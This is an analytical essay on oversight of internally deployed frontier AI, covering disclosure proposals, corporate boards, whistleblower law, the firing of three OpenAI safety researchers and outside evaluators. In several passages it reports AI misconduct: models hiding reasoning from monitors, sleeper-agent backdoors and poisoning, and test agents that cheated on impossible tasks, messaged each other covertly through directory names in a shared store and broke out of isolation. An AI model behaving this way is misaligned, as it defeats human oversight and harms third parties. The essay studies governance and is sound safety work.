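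The claim that the group will be fooled depends on distinguishing two kinds of fault. Some still allow engineers to correct the system, so they can be repaired as they are found. Others lead the system to prevent people from noticing or fixing them. Kokotajlo argues that a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers. He expects a hurried project to have at least a few. The rough probabilities he gives for different outcomes add up to only 95% and include two categories he never defines, so they lend the argument little support. Mills's sources provide better support, though they are unnamed. They told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading explanation for the people monitoring them.

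If that is true, it also creates a problem for Kokotajlo's remedy. When a system can deceive everyone who examines it, a thousand examiners may do no better than thirty. If a company published its methods for catching deception, later models might also learn from the text how to evade them. More researchers would still improve the odds of finding a better method, but they would need time, which openness alone doesn't provide.

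Kokotajlo argues that even well-meaning people would be tempted by power. Leaders who had taken reckless risks, for example, might fear a trial and ask their AI how to avoid one. He expects them to let the president in on the secret, so that the White House would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Information alone doesn't take power away from anyone, and Kokotajlo admits that under his own proposals the same small group would still make the decisions. Courts, legislators and the company's employees would need the information to intervene, but openness would help only if they were able to act on what they learned.

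The most serious objection to openness is that it would speed up rivals. Kokotajlo used to hold this view, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. This seems too strong. A company that still spends much of its computing power on products could move more of it to research after learning that a competitor had automated its laboratory. Even just knowing that a method works would help rivals decide which of their own ideas to fund.

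Publicity could also help thieves by showing them which company has something worth stealing. Kokotajlo replies that the Chinese government will know anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb than Congress did. That is a fair point about China, but it doesn't apply to criminal gangs, which have fewer spies.

These objections apply much more to releasing methods and giving broad access than to publishing what a model can do and why the company considers it safe. Kokotajlo's own compromise keeps the weights secret. He also wants employees to be free to criticise the company's safety case (its written argument that a system is safe enough) without asking permission. The public could learn a lot from this, even though a rival would learn little.

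### The security argument

In AI Frontiers, Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya call for similar transparency, but they start from the danger of theft. A country that steals a released model is still months behind the leader, so it has to steal the internal model to catch up. The internal model becomes more valuable to steal as it gets closer to automating AI research. They fear that China could steal such a model and then use its greater energy supply to overtake the United States.

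Sabotage is another concern. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that pass safety tests but misbehave when they encounter a particular trigger. Another group manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. Someone who tampered with an internal model could therefore corrupt the systems it later helped to train.

Companies have their own reasons to prevent all this, but Delaney and Acharya doubt these are enough. Strict security is expensive and slows a company down while its competitors carry on. Some of the work, such as fixing faults in free software that the whole industry uses, benefits rivals equally. And a company that waits for a serious theft before improving its security will probably be too late.

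They therefore want the US government to require information about the most capable internal systems and how companies use and protect them. Government specialists would test models earlier and share intelligence about attackers. Delaney and Acharya also think a gap of some months between internal use and release is useful if the right people know about it. During that time, a company could let security firms use the model to find and repair software flaws before criminals have anything similar.

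They and Kokotajlo disagree about who those people are. A confidential report to the government protects secrets better than a public one, but if Kokotajlo is right about the White House, it may reach only people who have joined the conspiracy. Also sending reports to a legislature or an independent regulator would partly address his concern, but would slightly increase the risk of leaks.

### Apollo's primer, and what has changed since

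Apollo's April 2025 paper was the first broad treatment of the subject. Stix and colleagues focused on two dangers. A company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, for AI research, where it could gain resources and shape its successors. A company might also advance so quickly in private that it gained enough power to threaten democratic government before anyone noticed.

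They compared AI with industries that handle dangerous products, such as pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where rules apply well before anything goes on sale. They then recommended that companies:

- test for scheming before internal use;
- decide who may use each system, and for what;
- set up a board and a technical team to oversee internal use;
- give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal deployment begins;
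- plan with governments for emergencies.

Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now apply to internal use, so the most striking claim by Stix and colleagues, that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", is no longer true. They had partly anticipated this when they reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than a public release. They also wrote that there was no public evidence about whether companies used internal systems with minimal scrutiny. By late 2026 there was a good deal of such evidence, and much of it, such as the missing filters at Anthropic, was unflattering to the companies.

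Their prediction that companies would use some advanced systems internally without ever releasing them has held up well, as Model 2 shows. So has their complaint that outsiders can't judge the risks of such systems from public evidence. The new rules require companies to report on internal use, but according to Charnock and colleagues, neither California's law nor the EU code specifies what companies must disclose about it.

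### What a company could disclose

Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a list of fifteen questions in four categories. The table gives a shortened version.

| Category | What the company would report | Main cost of reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are clearly better; scores on tests of AI research skills; share of internal computing power they use | Reveals research strategy and may spur rivals; the tests take work |
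| Usage | Which tasks they do; how long they run without human direction; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Reveals working methods; may alarm the public or regulators |
| Safety measures | How staff monitor and restrict the models; whether anyone has tried to defeat these safeguards; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | May help attackers, or the models, to get round the safeguards |
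| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for staff; warning signs and planned responses; how often the company reviews its rules; who has access | Exposes weak procedures, and may discourage a company from looking for them |

They would start with four of the fifteen, chosen because they are useful and should cost companies little:

- the behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond;
- the ways in which internal models surpass public ones;
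- the safeguards in place;
- the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

This is a sensible minimum for preventing accidents, but it leaves out who has access. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's fear of a small group with too much power would make that a priority. Disclosing roughly how many people have access, and how senior they are, would reveal few technical secrets.

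For now, Charnock and colleagues let companies decide what goes into the public summary and what only regulators and trusted evaluators see, which gives companies considerable room to hide embarrassing facts. Anthropic's August report illustrates this. Anthropic had the model Mythos 5 review a draft, with access to internal messages and code. According to The Next Web, the review included the criticisms that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, and that it could have given a less specific account instead. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but kept the incident out.

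Internal models have no release date that could set the deadline for a report, and engineers may retrain one and return it to use within the same week. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly, for example in a way that undermines its latest safety case. If little had changed, the company could mostly confirm its previous report, but would still have to mention any new privileged use.

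Ninety days is about the low end of Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months. If he is right, outsiders would usually learn of a major new capability before the company chose to announce it. But the company would decide what counts as significant, and Charnock and colleagues concede that frequent reporting could tempt it to rush the work or report badly. Reporting on a fixed date is less informative than reporting after a well-chosen trigger but much easier to enforce, so it makes sense to have both.

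They do not estimate how much money or staff time the reports would take. They expect most of it to be spent at the beginning, when a company has to list all its internal models and who uses them for what. Later reports could reuse test results and documents that the company already produces. The initial list seems worth the effort even if nobody outside the company ever reads it, because a company can hardly supervise internal models it can't list.

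Reports are also hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written report leaves a record that regulators can use if the truth comes out later. That record may deter lies but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the feedback platforms where its biological filters were not running. It raised the rating to low in August, after discovering the problem. No reader of the February report could have found the mistake, because the people who wrote it did not know about the problem either.

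## Checks from inside: boards, safety committees and employees who report

A company's directors and employees are well placed to check a closed project. Directors have a legal right to information that most outsiders can only request, and employees often have it already. But directors get most of their information from the executives they supervise, and employees depend on those executives for their jobs.

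### What directors, committees and trustees can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. A director can also ask a court for access to the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to her position. An assessor working under a contract usually has much weaker rights. But a director has to know which records to ask for, so her right is most useful if she already suspects a problem.

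A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and the foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its role was to make recommendations to the board on critical safety and security decisions. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) describes its public mandate in those terms in a letter to Sam Altman, but the committee has gained power since its creation. In September 2024, OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could delay a release over safety concerns. When Delaware's attorney general allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, OpenAI accepted terms under which the committee can require safety measures and halt a release.

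The power to halt a release would have been of little use in July 2026, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. To prevent the attack, the committee would have needed to know how engineers isolated and monitored their tests, long before there was a product to approve.

The committee depends on staff for such knowledge. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had put "all governance" of safety under an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. Rotation brings in fresh views, but a leader may later have to work again for someone whose project she has criticised. By the time of that report, OpenAI had also spread its preparedness work, which covers tests for catastrophic risks, across several teams. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded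 the preparedness team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The public can't easily tell which account is right, but a director could ask who is on the team, what they tested last month and who can overrule them.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The trustees can't halt a training run themselves, but they can replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive. This takes time and would be a drastic response to a faulty filter. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

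The Trust recently gained a more practical power: it can demand an outside review of the Risk Reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. The Next Web and Mowshowitz (thezvi) note that it did not demand one for the August 2026 report. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees should at least ask for a review next time. That seems right, especially since the August report had to correct the one before it.

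### Directors who found out late

Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2024 she said on a podcast that nobody had told the board in advance and that its members learned of the launch from Twitter. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, cited press coverage of her account in a letter that year to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

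Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, and she was not speaking under oath. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that a review had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety. His reply dealt with why the directors dismissed Altman, not whether they knew about ChatGPT. There may be an innocent explanation, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and executives may not have thought it important enough for the board. But if executives decide what is important enough, the board will miss whatever they underestimate, and almost everyone underestimated ChatGPT.

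A test of GPT-4 in India is a clearer failure because it broke a rule. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such uses, but Warren and Trahan write that Microsoft tested an early version of the model in India before the board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who argues against secret AGI, made this claim publicly. Microsoft at first denied it, then reversed its position.

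The test was small, and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. Microsoft's denial is more worrying. Either its representatives knew about the test and denied it, or they did not know what one of the company's teams had done, which is at least as likely in so large a company. If they did not know, a director who asked Microsoft about the test might have received a sincere but wrong answer.

OpenAI's board used its greatest power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the directors reportedly believed he had misled them, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had reportedly compiled about 20 examples. But 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned within days. Directors may be unable to sustain a decision they can't explain, and much of their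 evidence may be confidential.

The review that followed concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. Transformer, citing The Washington Post, reports that employees had no confidential way to share relevant information with the investigators. This weakens the finding considerably, because employees are the people most likely to know whether a chief executive misled his board, and they had just seen Altman defeat the directors who tried to dismiss him.

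### Eleven months without a filter

A board can be badly informed even if nobody misleads it. Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months on the platforms where hired workers rate its models' answers, and its staff did not notice. The workers produced about 133 million exchanges in that time. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with a model, not just choose between prepared answers.

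The Next Web traces the failure to a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The setting stopped the filters from blocking and also turned off logging, so the log was empty, just as it would have been if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. If logging had stayed on, reviewers could have seen alarming entries.

Outside vendors vetted the workers. Anthropic later found that many of them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for, and wrote that such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer.

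When Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards, its model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff found no clear misuse in those they read, though a handful had possible harmful as well as legitimate uses. This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on one Claude model having recognised the dangerous messages among so many. But Anthropic also concluded that it is now more likely to have other, unknown problems of this kind in its supervision.

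The February 2026 Risk Report missed the gap because its writers had not considered the feedback platforms a source of risk. This is an ordinary mistake, and the usual remedy is to assign someone to look for sources of risk the writers missed.

By August the problem was partly one of judgement. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 reviewed the new report and wrote that the decision to raise the risk rating for misaligned models was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A board needs to hear such disagreements while executives can still change the report, preferably from the people who disagree.

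### What internal auditors would add

Large companies in many other industries have an internal audit function, a group of employees who check whether the company follows its own rules and report to a committee of directors. This works only if executives can't edit the auditors' findings or dismiss the chief auditor without the board's agreement. Auditors check whether the safety team's tests took place, whether its safeguards are switched on and whether anyone acted on its warnings, but they don't replace that team.

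An auditor could probably have found Anthropic's gap in a day or two. She could have listed every place where people use the company's models and tested some of them with a harmless message designed to trigger the filter. On the feedback platforms, the filter would not have blocked the message and the log would not have recorded it. She would not have needed to understand biology or read any of the 133 million exchanges.

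The weak point of an internal audit is the auditor's list of platforms. If she copied it from the Risk Report, she would miss any platform the report left out. She should instead compile it from independent records, such as payments to vendors or the accounts that send traffic to the models. Internal auditors are also employees with salaries and shares, so they may go easy on a company whose success benefits them financially.

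In a letter that relies on The New York Times, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats say two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. Constantin (2026) summarises the lawmakers' letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

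Someone did notice the fault here, but the warning went to people who had a schedule to keep. An auditor could have taken it to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said in July that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the attack (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). We can't tell from that what its members knew beforehand. In September Blumenthal asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had ever rejected its recommendations. Dated committee minutes would answer both questions.

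California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. He has a point, since other companies' models have escaped tests too, but that doesn't answer the charge that executives heard a specific warning and went ahead. If the two employees testify, a court could learn exactly what they said and to whom.

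### Agreements that keep employees quiet

Most technology workers sign a confidentiality agreement when they join a company. It forbids them to share the company's secrets, usually even after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement forbids signers to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and based entirely on public information.

Suppose a researcher leaves because a model failed an important safety test. If she has signed only a confidentiality agreement, she can say that she thinks the company is reckless, but she can't describe the test. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she can't do either. Some agreements also forbid people to mention that the agreement exists. Outsiders then can't tell whether former employees are satisfied or have promised to keep quiet, which makes the agreement a deep secret in Pozen's sense.

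It emerged in 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements tied to their shares. Anyone who refused risked losing shares that were often worth more than several years' salary. Kokotajlo refused and gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI exodus*, but he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement. Few people would give up that much for the right to criticise a former employer, so the public silence of other former employees was very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

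After protests, OpenAI said it would release former employees from these agreements. Altman said he had not known about the threat to their shares and was embarrassed by it. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company with the change but said people might still fear being fired or sued for damages.

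In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, alleging that OpenAI had illegally used restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements. The commission's rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to it, even by contract. The complaint led Senator Charles Grassley to ask OpenAI for proof that it was not silencing its staff.

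The dispute also covered what employees might have reported. According to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), Grassley's letter cited a report that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful. An internal auditor with the test plan and computer logs could have settled much of this within a week.

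### The "right to warn"

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces it. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers of AI come from legal conduct. An engineer who thought a legal experiment could kill people had no clear protection for reporting it.

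The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no taking away of shares as punishment for it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- freedom for current and former employees to criticise the company in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

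The first three are easy to defend. The fourth is harder, because it would let an employee decide that the official channels had failed and then publish a secret. An impatient or mistaken employee could do serious damage, especially if the secret is a method for making weapons or getting round a safeguard. But a company that knows its staff can never go public has little reason to make the internal channels work. Requiring the employee to wait for a fixed period before publishing, except in an emergency, would remove much of the difficulty.

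The letter contained few facts about what the companies had done wrong. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group called OpenAI reckless without offering many details, which was a fair criticism of the letter as evidence. But the signatories had already said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Readers who had not seen those agreements could not tell how much more the signatories had to say.

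### Whom the law protects

Lawmakers have since adopted parts of this programme. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In the US Congress, Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The table shows whom each measure covers and includes California's older law for employees in general.

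| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate |
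| California's general law | Employees in any job | A suspected breach of a law or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former workers | A breach of the AI Act | The company's own channel or a public authority; the public only in limited cases |
| US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a serious danger from AI, or a security weakness that could let foreigners steal the technology | A regulator, the US attorney general, Congress, or a superior |

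California's frontier AI act covers only employees whose job includes assessing catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An engineer on a sales tool who comes across a dangerous experiment is not covered, and neither is a worker employed by one of Anthropic's vendors. A vendor's worker who had noticed the missing biological filters would have been in a weaker position than Anthropic's own safety staff, although she used the faulty platform every day. In Europe, the directive might have covered her if the gap breached the AI Act.

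The act is stronger on what happens after a report. Large developers must offer covered staff an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates on their response, and pass reports and responses to officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer, the company must leave that officer out when it passes the report on. This gives directors a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2022. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

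The EU directive allows workers to go public when official channels have failed to act in time or when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. This is close to the fourth principle of the 2024 letter. But a member state's courts would probably be little help to someone fired by a Californian company in San Francisco.

The federal bill would protect the most people in the United States, including contractors, but it seems not to have become law by the autumn of 2026. On 29 October, Casar's group wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They would probably not have needed that promise if a federal statute already prohibited such firings.

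Neither California law protects someone who takes a secret to a journalist or to a private safety organisation such as METR. A company can authorise its staff to speak to such an organisation, but if it later says that someone exceeded that authorisation, the dispute is about the company's own rules, which may not be written down.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

That is roughly what happened to three OpenAI safety researchers in autumn 2026. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had led a well-known 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which Jasmine Wang co-wrote. A chain of thought is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, and people can check it for signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive them. All three researchers feared that new designs would make models reason in ways nobody could read.

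The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

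Korbak was in contact with Greenblatt through his work. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which METR had hired Greenblatt. The two used OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he told colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

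On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal investigation of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

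The news broke on 1 October, and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) gives the same date for the dismissals. A week later, Korbak described his dismissal in a post on X, quoted by The Indian Express (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI's only stated reason was the way he had communicated with METR. According to Korbak, the company did not tell him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing.

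Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang heard a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. According to Financial Express, she said that her phone combined the executive's messages with her own, that she opened a sensitive one by mistake, and that she told the executive immediately.

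The three also published a letter on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's board members and to three advisory bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They denied having leaked to The Information. They wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. They asked OpenAI to:

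- keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping it;
- preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models;
- keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

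OpenAI gives a different account. On 1 October a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 9 October the company's research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

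OpenAI told NPR that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox as such, which leaves open whether it objected to something Wang did there. OpenAI's leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations and were completing contracts with outside assessors.

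### Which account is more likely

OpenAI had reason to look hard for a leak. Someone had told reporters about the design of its newest model, and a design is small enough to pass on in a conversation. The Free Press Journal reports that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Letting every employee decide which details are sensitive would also be unwise. Balesni may have removed everything he thought was secret and still left in something that would help a competitor.

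The company had also tolerated a lot of criticism from the three, so it had earlier opportunities to punish them for their opinions if it had wanted to. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. Mowshowitz quotes this post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, along with one in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%.

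But the researchers' explanation fits several facts better. OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety advocates at the same hour and, by their account, gave none of them a written reason. It had assigned one of them to talk to outsiders, then cited his contacts with them. Wang says she reported her own mistake, which someone intending to misuse an inbox would be unlikely to do. The disappearing messages prove little, because someone protecting secrets from thieves has as good a reason to use them as a leaker does. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

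OpenAI's agreement with the letter is also weak evidence because, as Mowshowitz points out, the company would have expressed it whether or not it was sincere. Its actions toward outside assessors will be more informative. OpenAI has since said that it ran a pilot inside the company with researchers from METR and Redwood, so it has not cut off contact, which the three had feared.

Mowshowitz compares the case with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. Aschenbrenner says he had taken security concerns to the board and that OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext. By his account, the company gave him a specific reason, which was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, though he had first removed what he considered sensitive. OpenAI looked worse when he made this public, so it may have learned to say less. That would explain its vagueness in 2026 but would not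 show whether it had good reasons this time.

Even Balesni, one of the researchers, accepts that there may have been no plot. He wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Security officers under pressure to find a leaker would naturally start with the people who talked to outsiders most, and safety researchers did so as part of their work.

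The public record doesn't show which account is true. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the three mishandled, or who received it. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Some of the messages that could show whether the researchers did what they were accused of no longer exist, because they were set to disappear. Nobody outside the company knows what happened to the other employees the security team questioned. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders but kept their jobs, that would suggest OpenAI applied its rules selectively.

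Four records would help most: the policy on outside contacts as it stood in August, the authorisation that Balesni says he received, the investigators' report, and any messages in which executives discussed the three researchers before the leak. Casar's group asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what information the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. A lawsuit could force the company to hand over more. California's frontier AI act might help Korbak if he could show that he was dismissed partly for warning his superiors about a catastrophic risk. His work on the attack probably makes him a covered employee. His messages to METR would not count, because METR is not on the act's list of recipients.

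Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three employees, the dismissals can discourage others from talking to outsiders. Someone who doesn't know which rule the three broke can't be sure of following it, so she may avoid these conversations altogether. Wang says she worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing anything about the three. It could publish the rules its researchers asked for and name someone outside the research and security teams who can say in advance whether a particular conversation is allowed.

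## Outside evaluators and the terms of their access

An outside evaluator doesn't depend on the company for her job, so she can report bad news with less risk than an employee. But she sees only what the company agrees to show her, and in return she usually lets it remove secrets from what she publishes. The value of her report depends largely on the terms of that agreement.

### Levels of access

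An evaluator who wants to know whether a company's released model cheats on tests can give it difficult tasks and watch what it does, without involving the company. METR has tested several DeepSeek models this way, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Other researchers can repeat such tests, which makes the results easy to trust. But the tests can't show how often the model cheated during training, and they reveal nothing about models the company hasn't released.

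An outside evaluator with access to an unreleased model can find a problem while the company still has time to fix it. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But such tests can miss dangers that appear only in use. On 26 June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than two weeks later, copies of that model were among the OpenAI agents that found one another on an unauthorised message board and looked for ways to cheat. An evaluation of a single agent could hardly have predicted this.

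Documents let an evaluator check the company's reasoning. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the unredacted draft of its report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and it supplied an unredacted report again for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR published that review in two versions, the second of which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. But a reviewer can't easily tell from documents what the company itself overlooked, such as the biological filters that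 were not running on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

Employees can tell an outside evaluator what is missing from the documents, says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer might mention that a test crashed half the time, or that her team no longer trusts it. She might also be wrong, or say nothing for fear of losing her job, a fear some OpenAI staff reportedly had after the October dismissals.

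The evaluator would come closest to answering her question with training records, which include saved checkpoints, the tasks and rewards engineers gave the model, and transcripts of its actions and reasoning. She could look for when the cheating began and check whether training had rewarded it. METR wants investigators to answer this kind of question after a serious incident, and The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The records are often far too long for people to read, and an agent with enough access could have altered them.

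An evaluator with employee-like access can search code, internal messages and databases without requesting each item, so she may find things she didn't know to ask for. In October 2026 METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Most employees can't see everything either, so what an evaluator could find would depend on which employee's permissions she was given. With an ordinary engineer's, she might not learn that a tented project such as Strawberry existed. She would have a much better chance with those of the company's own risk team, provided that the team had been told about the project.

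### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed public example of what outsiders can do with partial access. In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

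Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how the isolation failed. The test's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat and noticed one another's activity in Artifactory, a shared store from which they installed software. Artifactory did not keep its users apart, so an agent could leave a message by creating a directory with the message as its name. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

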